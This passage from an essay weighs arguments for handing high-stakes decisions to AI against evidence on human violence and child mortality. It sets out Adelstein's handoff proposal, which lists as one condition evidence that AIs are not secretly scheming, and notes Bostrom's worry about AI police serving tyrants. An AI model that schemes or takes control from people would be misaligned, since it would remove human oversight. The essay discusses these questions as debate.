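The numbers are guesses, but he gives an example of how one moral mistake could lose so much value. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. On critical-level views, an extra life adds value only if its well-being is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a civilisation creates a billion people with a well-being of 5 each. This is a gain of 5 billion under totalism but a loss of 5 billion on a critical-level view, because each life is 5 below the threshold. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and AIs that locked in our present opinions might preserve the wrong one for ever.

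If there are no moral truths to find, Adelstein wants the AIs to act as a parliament of moral theories. Each theory would get seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. This part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with contempt for people, since it makes their considered judgments the standard. He mainly complains that people seldom reflect, and seldom act on their conclusions when they do.

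Before most critical decisions pass to AIs, he would look for six things:

- Alignment, with strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The evidence could be good behaviour on important occasions when they could have misbehaved, or research that works out their motives from their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude, including a real interest in moral truth and some moral views that people don't already hold.
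- No lock-in, so that their values can still change in response to evidence.
- Coherence, meaning fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons. He says current AIs lack this.
- Enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and immense superiority over humans before they take most decisions.
- Testing on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

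All six conditions concern the machines, and none requires a low opinion of people. The second may be the hardest to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a follow-up essay on Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein acknowledges that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, though he thinks it reasonably likely that AIs can get good at finding them.

### What happens if people are better than he thinks

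Adelstein's argument for a handoff comes to roughly this.

1. AIs can become much more virtuous than people. (comparative claim)
2. AIs will understand difficult questions much better than people do. (comparative claim)
3. Some crucial decisions will come too fast for people to make. (comparative claim)
4. If people kept control and only took advice from AIs, they would ignore much of the most important moral advice. (conduct)
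5. People may not improve enough before the long-term future is settled. (a mild claim of fixity)
6. Good decisions matter more than human control over them. (a claim about the worth of self-rule)
7. So people should hand over most high-stakes decisions once AIs meet the conditions.

Even a population of saints would need time to notice a danger and talk it over. If an attack unfolded in a thousandth of a second, they would want a machine to respond, just as careful drivers want an airbag. They would also get difficult factual questions wrong. Steps 2 and 3 therefore don't depend on a low moral view of anyone. Step 1 assumes that people fall short of what a machine could be, which hardly anyone would deny, but people can fall short of an ideal and still be quite good.

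But saints would need to hand over only their urgent decisions. For the rest, they could ask the AIs for advice and follow it. The decisions that matter most on Adelstein's account don't all look urgent. He thinks most of the value in the future depends on how distant parts of space are used, and he points out that getting there would take a very long time.

The main alternative to his proposal, then, is for humans to stay in charge and consult very good AIs. He makes three objections to this. The first is again speed. The second is that a bad player who could veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make him play worse. The third is that people will oppose many of the most important moral decisions.

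The chess comparison is not decisive, because a veto does harm only when people use it badly. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 decisions and is right about 95 of them. If people always follow its advice, the veto does no harm. If they overrule it ten times, and it was right nine of those times, they lose nine good decisions and correct one bad one, which leaves 87 good decisions. A beginner who knew how good Carlsen was would rarely overrule him, so the veto would do little harm.

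Adelstein therefore has to explain why people would reject advice they had good reason to trust. He argues that they have limited "abstract moral motivation". They care about particular causes that move them, but not much about doing whatever turns out to be right. People who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour. If AIs reported that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, he expects most people would be indifferent. People would tend to ignore the most valuable advice, since they would already have made the changes they found easy.

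Without this claim, his case against human control with AI advice is much weaker. Part of it would still hold, because honest people might reject good advice that they couldn't understand or check. But a superintelligent adviser should be good at explaining its reasoning, and people who badly wanted to do right would have strong reason to listen.

Adelstein's evidence for the claim is mostly about private choices, which may be a poor guide to public ones. Someone who won't give up meat on their own might vote for a law that ends factory farming, because their sacrifice would then make a difference and their neighbours would have to make it too. His argument is about public decisions, so how people vote and what laws they accept would be better evidence than what they eat.

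A low estimate of people also appears in his reply to the worry that a handoff would take away their say. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. He says that nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop, and that few people object to denying children the vote. He adds that there could be vastly more digital minds than humans, so a handoff might help billions of beings for every human who lost a say. But this argument works only if AIs are more likely than humans to consider the interests of digital minds. If people would treat digital minds well anyway, taking away humans' say would achieve very little.

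### Persson and Savulescu on minds made for villages

Adelstein mentions evolution only briefly, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu base a whole argument on it. They want to change people, though, and leave them in charge. In a summary of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue that human morality developed in groups of no more than about 150 people, with simple tools that could affect only their own surroundings. Morality worked well enough in those conditions. People felt bad about hurting members of their group, cared about friends and family, and worried about the near future.

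The same habits of mind now leave people badly prepared. Most people feel little for distant strangers and less for people not yet born. They also feel less responsible for harm they cause together with many others. Climate change is especially hard for them to deal with because each driver's contribution is too small to notice, the worst damage lies decades ahead, and many of the victims will live in other countries.

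The danger is greater because harming people is much easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save as many at once. A living body is like a house of cards, which falls when someone removes a single card. At the extreme, a nuclear power could permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that such life would continue forever.

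Savulescu and Persson don't expect democracy to solve the problem. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which says that a large group of voters will almost certainly choose correctly if each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But the theorem also works in reverse, so if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Savulescu and Persson think something like this happens with climate policy. Real voters influence one another, so the actual odds are less extreme, but a bias that most voters share doesn't cancel out in the total.

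As a remedy, they propose moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They would add it to moral education, which they say has had only modest success in more than two thousand years. They admit that the research is at an early stage and may come too late or fail.

They argue that people behave dangerously under modern conditions, and that ordinary teaching hasn't changed this much but biological intervention might. They say explicitly that our genes don't doom us to destroy ourselves. Dietrich also appeals to evolution, but their charge is gentler than his. They think the same people would be perfectly adequate in a village, so the problem is a poor fit between human minds and modern circumstances.

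Savulescu and Persson write that power on this scale should go only to those who are "both morally enlightened and adequately informed". They aren't arguing for AI rule, but a reader could turn their claim into an argument for it. If moral enhancement failed and an AI met that description, the AI would seem to qualify. The reader would still have to show that the AI was in fact enlightened, and that people who lack enlightenment lose the right to govern themselves.

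The pair also raise a problem with their own proposal. People in their present "morally-inept state" would have to develop the enhancements, choose them and use them wisely. Adelstein's proposal has the same difficulty. If people would ignore AI advice about wild animals because they don't care enough, it is unclear why they would hand power to AIs that would act on it. He suggests that they might do so because the AIs were so capable, or because each side in a dispute expected the AIs to agree with it. He also thinks people might give up control because they came to appreciate the seriousness of human moral error, but this would require some of the motivation he says they lack.

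### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, imagine the God Machine, a computer that would govern people directly. It monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. It acts only to prevent grossly immoral behaviour such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

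They describe this as a thought experiment about why the idea repels us. They doubt such a machine will ever exist. They also don't count it as moral enhancement, because it removes the ability to do wrong without giving anyone better motives.

The bioethicist John Harris thinks that making people unable to do wrong would destroy something valuable, because a choice to do right is a person's own only if they could have done wrong. Other philosophers call this ability to do wrong the "freedom to fall". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the paper that began the dispute, Harris argued that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are education, upbringing and better general thinking.

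Persson and Savulescu answer with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a device in your brain would force you to choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly. You choose rightly for good reasons, so the device never switches on. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the device, since it played no part in your decision. Under the God Machine, most people would be in this position nearly all the time.

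Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* with examples of losses that the victim never discovers. He imagines that officials have secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but you have still lost a freedom that you valued. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep painkillers in case they want to end their lives, and a God Machine that secretly replaces the pills with sugar.

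These cases show that people can lose a freedom without noticing. They are less persuasive about the God Machine, because the ability to torture a child, unlike the ability to travel, is not worth having, or at least is worth very little compared with the harm to the child. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks a more careful account of the freedom to fall might escape the argument from the machine. Defenders of this freedom would still have to explain why it outweighs the good of people behaving morally.

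Robert Sparrow makes a stronger objection in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, drawing on the idea that freedom means not being under someone else's power. A slave whose kindly master never interferes still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment. The God Machine would hold that sort of power over everyone, including people who never think of hurting anyone.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would stay on the forbidden list whatever the assembly wanted. If members of the assembly were about to decide to take these acts off the list, the machine would change their minds. Many constitutions protect certain rights from the majority, but they don't alter the thoughts of legislators who want to amend them.

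The argument for the machine doesn't require a low opinion of humankind. The machine would save the victims of terrible crimes, and that would still be a reason to want it if only one person in a million committed them. In that world it would leave nearly everyone's decisions alone. Evidence that the average person is decent therefore doesn't answer the argument, and anyone who dislikes the machine will need objections about freedom, power or trust.

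### Bostrom's destructive few

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes this kind of reasoning more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. He calls their overall effect on the human condition "overwhelmingly positive". A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

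Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means roughly the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something as bad. The default condition is the present one, in which states can't reliably stop every individual from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

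To show how a black ball might work, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but a few would, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's about 8 billion people. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation wouldn't be saved even if everyone else behaved well.

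Persson and Savulescu use a similar premise in their 2011 case for bioenhancement. They write that even if only a "tiny fraction" of people wanted to do large-scale harm, a huge population would be bound to include some. They also argue from the narrow sympathies of nearly everyone, and only that argument includes a low view of people in general.

Bostrom also describes dangers that depend on ordinary motives and need no such killers. Two nuclear powers might each have a strong incentive to strike first, or billions of people might each gain a little from an activity that ruins the climate. Suppose a harmful activity would save each person some of their income, but civilisation would collapse if half the world took part. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half of us, and says this fits with how little most people give to global charity. This is an unflattering claim, but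 it concerns self-interest under particular incentives, and he doesn't condemn anyone for it.

Bostrom considers a surveillance system called the High-tech Panopticon as protection against the destructive few. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would search the recordings for signs of danger, but human officers would review the suspicious ones and decide what to do, so the AI would be closer to an assistant than a ruler. Bostrom describes the risks of tyranny and gives no overall verdict on whether states should build such a system. An argument from his hypothesis to AI government would need the further premise that AIs would use these powers better than people. In a note, he mentions the danger that an AI police force might let ruthless human leaders kill much of their own population without fear of revolt.

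### Is the low view hidden?

Most of these arguments don't fit Kidd's suspicion that transhumanists hold a low view of humanity and prefer not to talk about it. The table lists what each argument must assume and whether its author says so.

| Argument | What it needs people to be like | Is a low view stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Adelstein on speed and intelligence | Slower and less able than future AIs | Absent |
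| Adelstein on virtue | Less virtuous than AIs could be | Stated |
| Adelstein against human control with AI advice | Weakly motivated to do what is right as such | Stated |
| The same, over the long term | Still weakly motivated after years of help from AI | Partly stated, partly implied |
| Persson and Savulescu on bioenhancement | Too narrow in their concern for modern dangers | Stated |
| The God Machine | A few commit terrible crimes | Absent |
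| Bostrom on easy destruction | A few would destroy civilisation | Absent |
| Bostrom on bad incentives | Mostly self-interested when the incentives are strong | Self-interest stated, condemnation absent |

Persson and Savulescu are open about their low view of humanity. In a passage of their book quoted in Alexander Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work for the Very Reason It Is Claimed to Be Desirable* (2014), they say that human beings "are not by nature equipped with a moral psychology" that can cope with modern problems, and they make the same claim in the book's title.

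Adelstein's argument comes closest to omitting a premise it needs. He says that people have little moral motivation, that human decision-making has "improved dramatically over time", and that it may still not improve enough before the future is set. He doesn't say why AI wouldn't speed up the improvement. The AI he expects to transform philosophy might also be very good at moral education, or at showing people what life is like for a caged hen. He assumes that this wouldn't work well enough or soon enough. He may be right, but he gives little support for the assumption.

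### What each argument predicts about history

Unlike the claims about speed and intelligence, Adelstein's claim about motivation has implications for how people have treated one another. If people seldom act on moral conclusions that require them to give something up, reforms should mostly have come when they demanded little, were profitable or were emotionally vivid, and moral argument alone should rarely have persuaded a society to make a large sacrifice for strangers. Examples of such sacrifices would count against him, especially if they were common. The moral errors of earlier societies, which he also cites, are weaker evidence about motivation, because some people may never have heard a good argument against the practices they accepted.

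Persson and Savulescu say that our moral dispositions have stayed "virtually unchanged", so their argument predicts that cooperation will weaken as groups grow and victims become more distant, and that weapons will do more damage as they improve. Slow action on climate change fits this well, but the campaign against smallpox fits it less well. By their own account, smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a programme that had to reach every country eradicated it in about ten years. Rich countries were protecting themselves too, so the case doesn't prove much about altruism, but it does show that billions of people with moral dispositions suited to small groups can sometimes solve a global problem. A long fall in violence would also count against the prediction about weapons, although it couldn't rule out a single catastrophe worse than everything before it.

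Bostrom's argument about easy destruction is that whenever a terrible weapon becomes cheap and simple, somebody will use it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, which suggests that some people have the motive even when such weapons are hard to get. Evidence about ordinary people has little bearing on this argument. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the people who would use such weapons, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how few of them a new weapon would require. By the same reasoning, cutting their number to a tenth would reduce the risk by only about 17 to 33 percent.

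## Has human violence declined?

Dietrich thinks that people can't become good enough, and Persson and Savulescu say that our moral dispositions have hardly changed since we lived in small groups. If so, people should still kill one another about as often as they used to, or more often, given better weapons. Killing is a good test of such claims because it leaves bodies and often court records, while most lying and cruelty leave nothing to count. The best records cover homicide and war, and they show rather different trends.

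### Homicide since the Middle Ages

The criminologist Manuel Eisner gathered nearly 400 estimates of European homicide rates from before official statistics existed, and analysed them in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003). England's rate was about 23 killings per 100,000 people per year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, about 7 in the sixteenth and about 1 in the twentieth. The rate in the Low Countries started at more than 40 and fell to close to England's. Italy's started higher still and stayed high until well into the nineteenth century. In many Western countries the rate rose again from the 1960s to the early 1990s, then fell.

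The medieval figures are uncertain because historians count killings in whatever coroners' and court rolls survive, then divide by an estimated population. In a town of 5,000 people, two extra killings in a year raise the rate by 40 per 100,000. Medicine also complicates the comparison, since many people who died of stab wounds in 1350 would survive today. But even if modern surgeons could have saved half of England's medieval victims, the old rate would drop from 23 per 100,000 to between 11 and 12, which is still more than ten times the modern rate. Errors of this kind affect the estimated size of the decline, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

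The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in its *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) that 458,000 people worldwide died by homicide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000. The rate was about 15 in the Americas, 13 in Africa, and a little over 2 in Europe and Asia. The African figure is the least certain, because many countries there keep poor records. In its previous global study, from 2019, UNODC estimated that the world rate fell from 7.2 in 1992 to 6.1 in 2017. The number of victims rose over the same years, from about 396,000 to 464,000, because the population grew.

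### Pinker's conclusion and the years since

The psychologist Steven Pinker made Eisner's series famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which also gives figures on war, torture, executions and much else. He concluded that a person's chance of dying violently had fallen greatly over the centuries. By his figures, annual war deaths per 100,000 people worldwide fell from almost 300 in the Second World War to almost 30 in the Korean War, the low teens in the Vietnam era, and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century.

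Pinker attributed the decline in violence to effective states, trade and wider education, not to people being born kinder. On his account, everyone has motives that lead to violence, such as revenge and the wish to dominate, and capacities that restrain it, such as empathy, self-control and reason. He argued that these social changes gave the restraining capacities more influence. He also said that the decline could reverse.

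War has more or less declined, but the number of armed conflicts is at a record high. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives the newest counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the main source for this kind of research. In 2025 the program recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts, the most since 1992, each killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year.

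About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. *Conflict Trends*, a report by Siri Aas Rustad (2026) for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), attributes about 153,000 of these deaths to conflicts involving a state, including 94,700 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, many in the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan, and about 14,500 died in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. Rustad also reports more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before them. According to PRIO, every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the end of the Cold War.

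With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 153,000 battle deaths come to roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people, and all 244,600 deaths come to about 3. War is deadlier than it was when Pinker wrote, though still far less deadly than during the Korean or Vietnam wars. Homicide killed nearly twice as many people in 2021 as organised violence did in 2025.

Counts of recent war deaths tend to change as evidence comes in. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first counted almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program now puts that year at about 187,000. The counts also leave out people who die of hunger or disease because a war has wrecked their farms and hospitals.

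Homicide has still fallen over the past five centuries, but the decline in war looked much less impressive in 2026 than it had in 2011. Several statisticians had already warned that something like this could happen.

### Heavy tails

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) begin their warning with how widely wars vary in deadliness. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million, over 2,000 times as many. Human heights and weights vary far less.

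A quantity has a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but much less rare than everyday experience suggests. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights had a heavy tail but still averaged about 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be only 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass so many tiny people in a row that they might conclude giants had died out.

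The sizes of large wars fit a power law. In Clauset's fit, which covers the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x raised to the power −1.53, so the probability of a war larger than x is proportional to x raised to the power −0.53. The number of wars above a given size therefore falls by a factor of only about 3.4 when that size increases tenfold, and by a factor of about 39 when it increases a thousandfold, from the 7,061 minimum to about 7 million deaths. Out of 51 wars, we would expect one or two that big, and there were two, the world wars.

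Clauset and colleagues also offer an explanation for how wars get so large. They tracked annual deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that these could rise 10-fold or even 100-fold from one year to the next. Equally large drops were about as likely, except in very large civil wars, which tended to become less deadly. Because these changes multiply, a war that begins with 1,000 deaths a year and grows tenfold twice ends up killing 100,000 people a year. The death toll is therefore an unreliable measure of wickedness, since similar motives can lead to a brief border clash or a catastrophe, depending partly on what happens after the fighting starts.

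### What a long gap can prove

No war on the scale of the world wars has happened since 1945, a period of about 80 years that historians call the long peace. Suppose that wars above some very large size occur at random, once every 60 years on average, and that people and politics don't change. The probability of seeing none for 80 years is then e^(−80/60), or about 26 percent. A gap this long could therefore occur fairly easily even if human conduct had not changed.

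The gap would have to last about 180 years before its probability fell below 5 percent, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller did a similar calculation using historical wars. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars (wars that engulf the main powers) per century over five centuries, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the probability of going 70 years without one is about 24 percent, and it would take about 150 years without one to establish a trend towards peace.

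The long peace is some evidence that the world has become safer. If the rate of very large wars had halved in 1945, to one in 120 years, the probability of an 80-year gap would be about 51 percent, roughly twice what it would be if the rate had not changed. Someone who gave the two possibilities equal odds beforehand should now favour the safer world by about two to one. That supports mild optimism, but it is too weak to justify risking civilisation.

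People have made the opposite mistake before. The review *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought in the 1850s that wars were clearly becoming less frequent and marvelled that his country had remained at peace for nearly forty years. He was writing just after the Crimean War had ended that peace.

### Cirillo and Taleb's two thousand years

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, 2015) makes this case with a much longer record, covering 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that killed more than 3,000 people each. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million began 93 years apart on average, with wide variation, so sixty quiet years are too few to show whether such conflicts have become less likely. Since 1500, where the records are better, large conflicts appeared to arrive at random and at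 a steady rate.

Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the historical record makes war look less deadly than it is. When a few huge events account for most of the deaths, a sample will usually contain too few of them, and its average will be too low. They correct for this, capping the deaths in any war at the world's population. After scaling old wars up to today's population, they estimate that the true average is between about 1.8 and 2.9 times the recorded one, depending on which wars they include.

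Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb say the real figure could be a tenth of that. They tested their results by randomly removing up to a tenth of the large conflicts and by varying each death toll between its lowest and highest estimates, and the heavy tail remained nearly every time.

In one passage they say that the data neither support nor oppose a structural change in violence, but in another they say that humanity has been "as violent as usual" over the last 500 years. The evidence supports only the first, more cautious claim, because failing to find a trend in scarce and noisy data doesn't show that there isn't one. Their data also leave out ordinary homicide, which has clearly declined in Europe.

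### Clauset's test of the long peace

Clauset used a shorter but cleaner record, the 95 interstate wars in the standard Correlates of War dataset that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

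To find out whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95, so a war in 1990 was as likely to be large as a war in 1890. About 62 percent of the histories still contained a stretch of 64 years or more with at most five large wars. About 11 percent of the histories contained a burst of violence like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in a generation.

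Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any century.

His 62 percent is rather generous, though, because it counts a calm stretch anywhere in the 181 years, not just the one that began in 1940. We can instead check whether wars after 1945 were large less often than we would expect. About 38 of the 95 wars began after the Second World War. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the probability of getting five or fewer large wars would be only about 6 percent. That figure probably overstates how unusual the quiet is, since people picked out this period because it was quiet. A fair figure is somewhere between 6 and 62 percent, but nobody can say exactly where.

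In a related objection to Cirillo and Taleb, Michael Spagat and Pinker said that nobody can conclude that violence stayed the same after the Second World War without directly comparing the years before and after. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) summarises this objection and searches the whole record for dates when the pattern of deaths shifts, without choosing the dates in advance. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possibly others in the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of wars between states by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård that also put the most likely change at 1950, though 1939 and 1965 remained plausible.

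These results partly support Pinker. Changes on either side of the world wars could mean either that the world has been unusually peaceful since 1950, or that 1910 to 1950 was unusually violent and the world then returned to a more normal level. Both analyses also use data that end before 2010, so they don't cover the recent rise.

Clauset says that his test rules out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, and that 95 wars are too few to detect much. He also finds the apparent stability puzzling, considering how much population, trade, technology and the number of states have changed since 1823. He raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in parts of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and that the two trends roughly cancelled out.

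### Braumoeller on how often wars start

Pinker's critics mostly study how deadly wars are. Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), also studied how often states begin to use force against each other, which is arguably closer to a measure of conduct. He reports that, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019).

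He agreed with Clauset about deadliness. The Mershon Center, at his university, reports his finding that any apparent decline is within the normal range of variation. According to a page on his project, *Trends in International Warfare*, the chance of an exceptionally deadly war is at least as high now as it was in the 1930s.

This is evidence against the view that war has been dying out since Napoleon, but it gives little support to the claim that human violence is fixed, because the rate quadrupled and then halved. According to the same page, the rate at which conflicts begin depends strongly on the international order, meaning the arrangements of rules, alliances and power among states. People made those arrangements and can remake them, for better or worse. The jump from two conflicts between states in 2023 to eight in 2025 suggests that they can do so quickly.

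### Rates and absolute numbers

Part of the dispute is about whether to divide deaths by population. A conflict that killed 250,000 people in 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, would have killed 10 in every 100,000. The same death toll in 2025 would be about 3 in every 100,000. Pinker prefers the rate because it approximates the risk to an average person. Cirillo and Taleb cite the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asks why we should be content with only a relative decrease. He says Pinker's logic implies that two million war deaths a year might satisfy Pinker once the world has nine billion people.

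Clauset objects on more technical grounds to dividing by world population, which assumes that each additional person adds equally to the violence everywhere. Doubling Canada's population would then make a war in Yemen proportionally worse, but wars don't work like that. Population has grown so much in two centuries that the division nearly always produces a decline, even if wars haven't changed.

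Measuring war deaths relative to world population instead of in absolute numbers can change whether war appears to have declined. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), Stijn van Weezel examined 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and estimated the probability that large wars had become a smaller share of the total. With absolute death counts, the average probability of a decline was at most 0.37, whichever year he used as the dividing line. When he divided deaths by world population, the probability exceeded 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, and was highest with 1947 as the dividing line.

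Absolute numbers and rates are both legitimate measures, but they suit different arguments. Benatar's case against having children is about the total harm people do, which can rise as the population grows even if each person becomes more peaceful. The claim of fixity is about how people behave, so a rate is usually the better guide. Rates work well for homicide, because a killing typically involves a few people and twice as many people might be expected to commit twice as many murders. They work less well for war, because a handful of leaders can start one whether they govern five million people or five hundred million.

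Population also complicates the argument about prehistory. Pinker cited 21 archaeological sites where, on average, about 15 percent of people seemed to have died violently, far more than in modern states. But small groups can easily reach high percentages. If a raid kills three people in a band of 50, the band has lost 6 percent of its members, and hardly any modern state has lost so large a share in a whole war. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson also replied in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the sites were a selection of unusually violent cases. José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) estimated from rates of killing in more than a thousand mammal species that about 2 percent of deaths among the earliest humans were violent, and found that the share later rose and fell with changes in how societies were organised.

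Nobody knows whether early humans were much more violent than we are. That dispute is less important here because the last few centuries provide better evidence about whether people can change.

### What follows for the claim of fixity

The homicide record is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that human violence is fixed. England's homicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people to about 1 in some twenty-five generations, far too quickly for evolution to be a plausible explanation. People with much the same inherited tendencies became perhaps ten or twenty times less likely to kill one another. Dietrich may be right that evolution gave us dangerous preferences, but social change greatly reduced killing in England, which counts against his further claim that social reform can't do enough about those preferences.

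Even if people improve only up to a limit, as he could reply, most of the world hasn't reached it. If every region had matched Europe's 2021 homicide rate of about 2.2 per 100,000 people, roughly 174,000 people would have died by homicide that year instead of 458,000. This would require people to behave only as well as hundreds of millions of Europeans already do.

Homicide may have fallen because people feared punishment rather than because they became kinder, and Pinker himself gives strong states much of the credit. But people staffed the courts and police forces that helped to reduce it, so the decline at least shows that humans can build institutions that restrain humans. That is a partial reply to anyone who argues for AI rule on the grounds that people behave better under a powerful authority and would behave better still under a more powerful one. Falling homicide is also weak evidence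 about whether moral standards improved along with behaviour, and about the treatment of animals, which is a large part of Benatar's and Dietrich's arguments.

The war record is consistent with either a real but modest improvement since 1945 or a long run of luck. Because a few enormous wars dominate that record, neither the world wars nor the long peace that followed can prove whether people have changed.

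The danger of war, though, may matter more to the case for handing control to AI than whether violence has declined. Clauset's estimate of a 43 percent chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War would be alarming even if nearly everybody were decent, so someone who wants machines to control the weapons can cite it without condemning humankind. They would still have to show that the machines would make such a war less likely, and they can't do that with two centuries of data on wars between human governments.

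## What does the fall in deaths from disease show about people?

A fall in homicide is fairly direct evidence of how people behave, because each killing is something a person did. A fall in deaths from disease is harder to interpret, because usually nobody intends those deaths, and for most of history nobody knew how to prevent them. But disease has killed far more people than violence has, and the decline is so large that anyone defending humanity is likely to cite it.

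### How many children used to die

According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about half of all children died before age 15 in nearly every past society that researchers have studied. The share was 40 percent in Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about 45 percent in France and about half in Bavaria. It averaged 49 percent across 17 hunter-gatherer societies. Burial sites and old registers tend to miss small children, so the true figures may be higher. Slow population growth is separate evidence that many children died. If couples have four children on average and all survive to have families, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past commonly had more than four, yet populations barely grew.

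Modern figures usually cover deaths before the age of five. The share of children who die that young fell from nearly one in four in 1950 to one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 (37.4 per 1,000) in 2024, according to Parrou and Kraus (2026) in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*. The latest United Nations estimates, in UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), put the number of deaths in 2024 at 4.9 million.

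At a death rate of 37.4 per 1,000 births, 4.9 million deaths of young children imply about 131 million births. If one in 11 of those children had died, as in 1990, the total would have been about 11.9 million deaths. The fall in the death rate since 1990 therefore saves about 7 million young children a year, roughly ten times the number of people who die each year from homicide and organised violence combined.

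Progress has slowed, though. UNICEF calculates that the rate fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. It would halve in about 18 years at the earlier pace and in about 46 at the later one. The slowdown began a decade before the aid cuts of 2025, so the cuts can't be the main cause.

Some countries improved very quickly. Parrou and Kraus report that Rwanda's rate fell from 184 per 1,000 in 2000 to 38, helped by 58,000 community health workers, four in every village, who treat children where they live. In 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and many ordinary villagers had murdered hundreds of thousands of people in a genocide. Any general judgment of people has to account for both the genocide and the work that saved these children.

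### How smallpox ended

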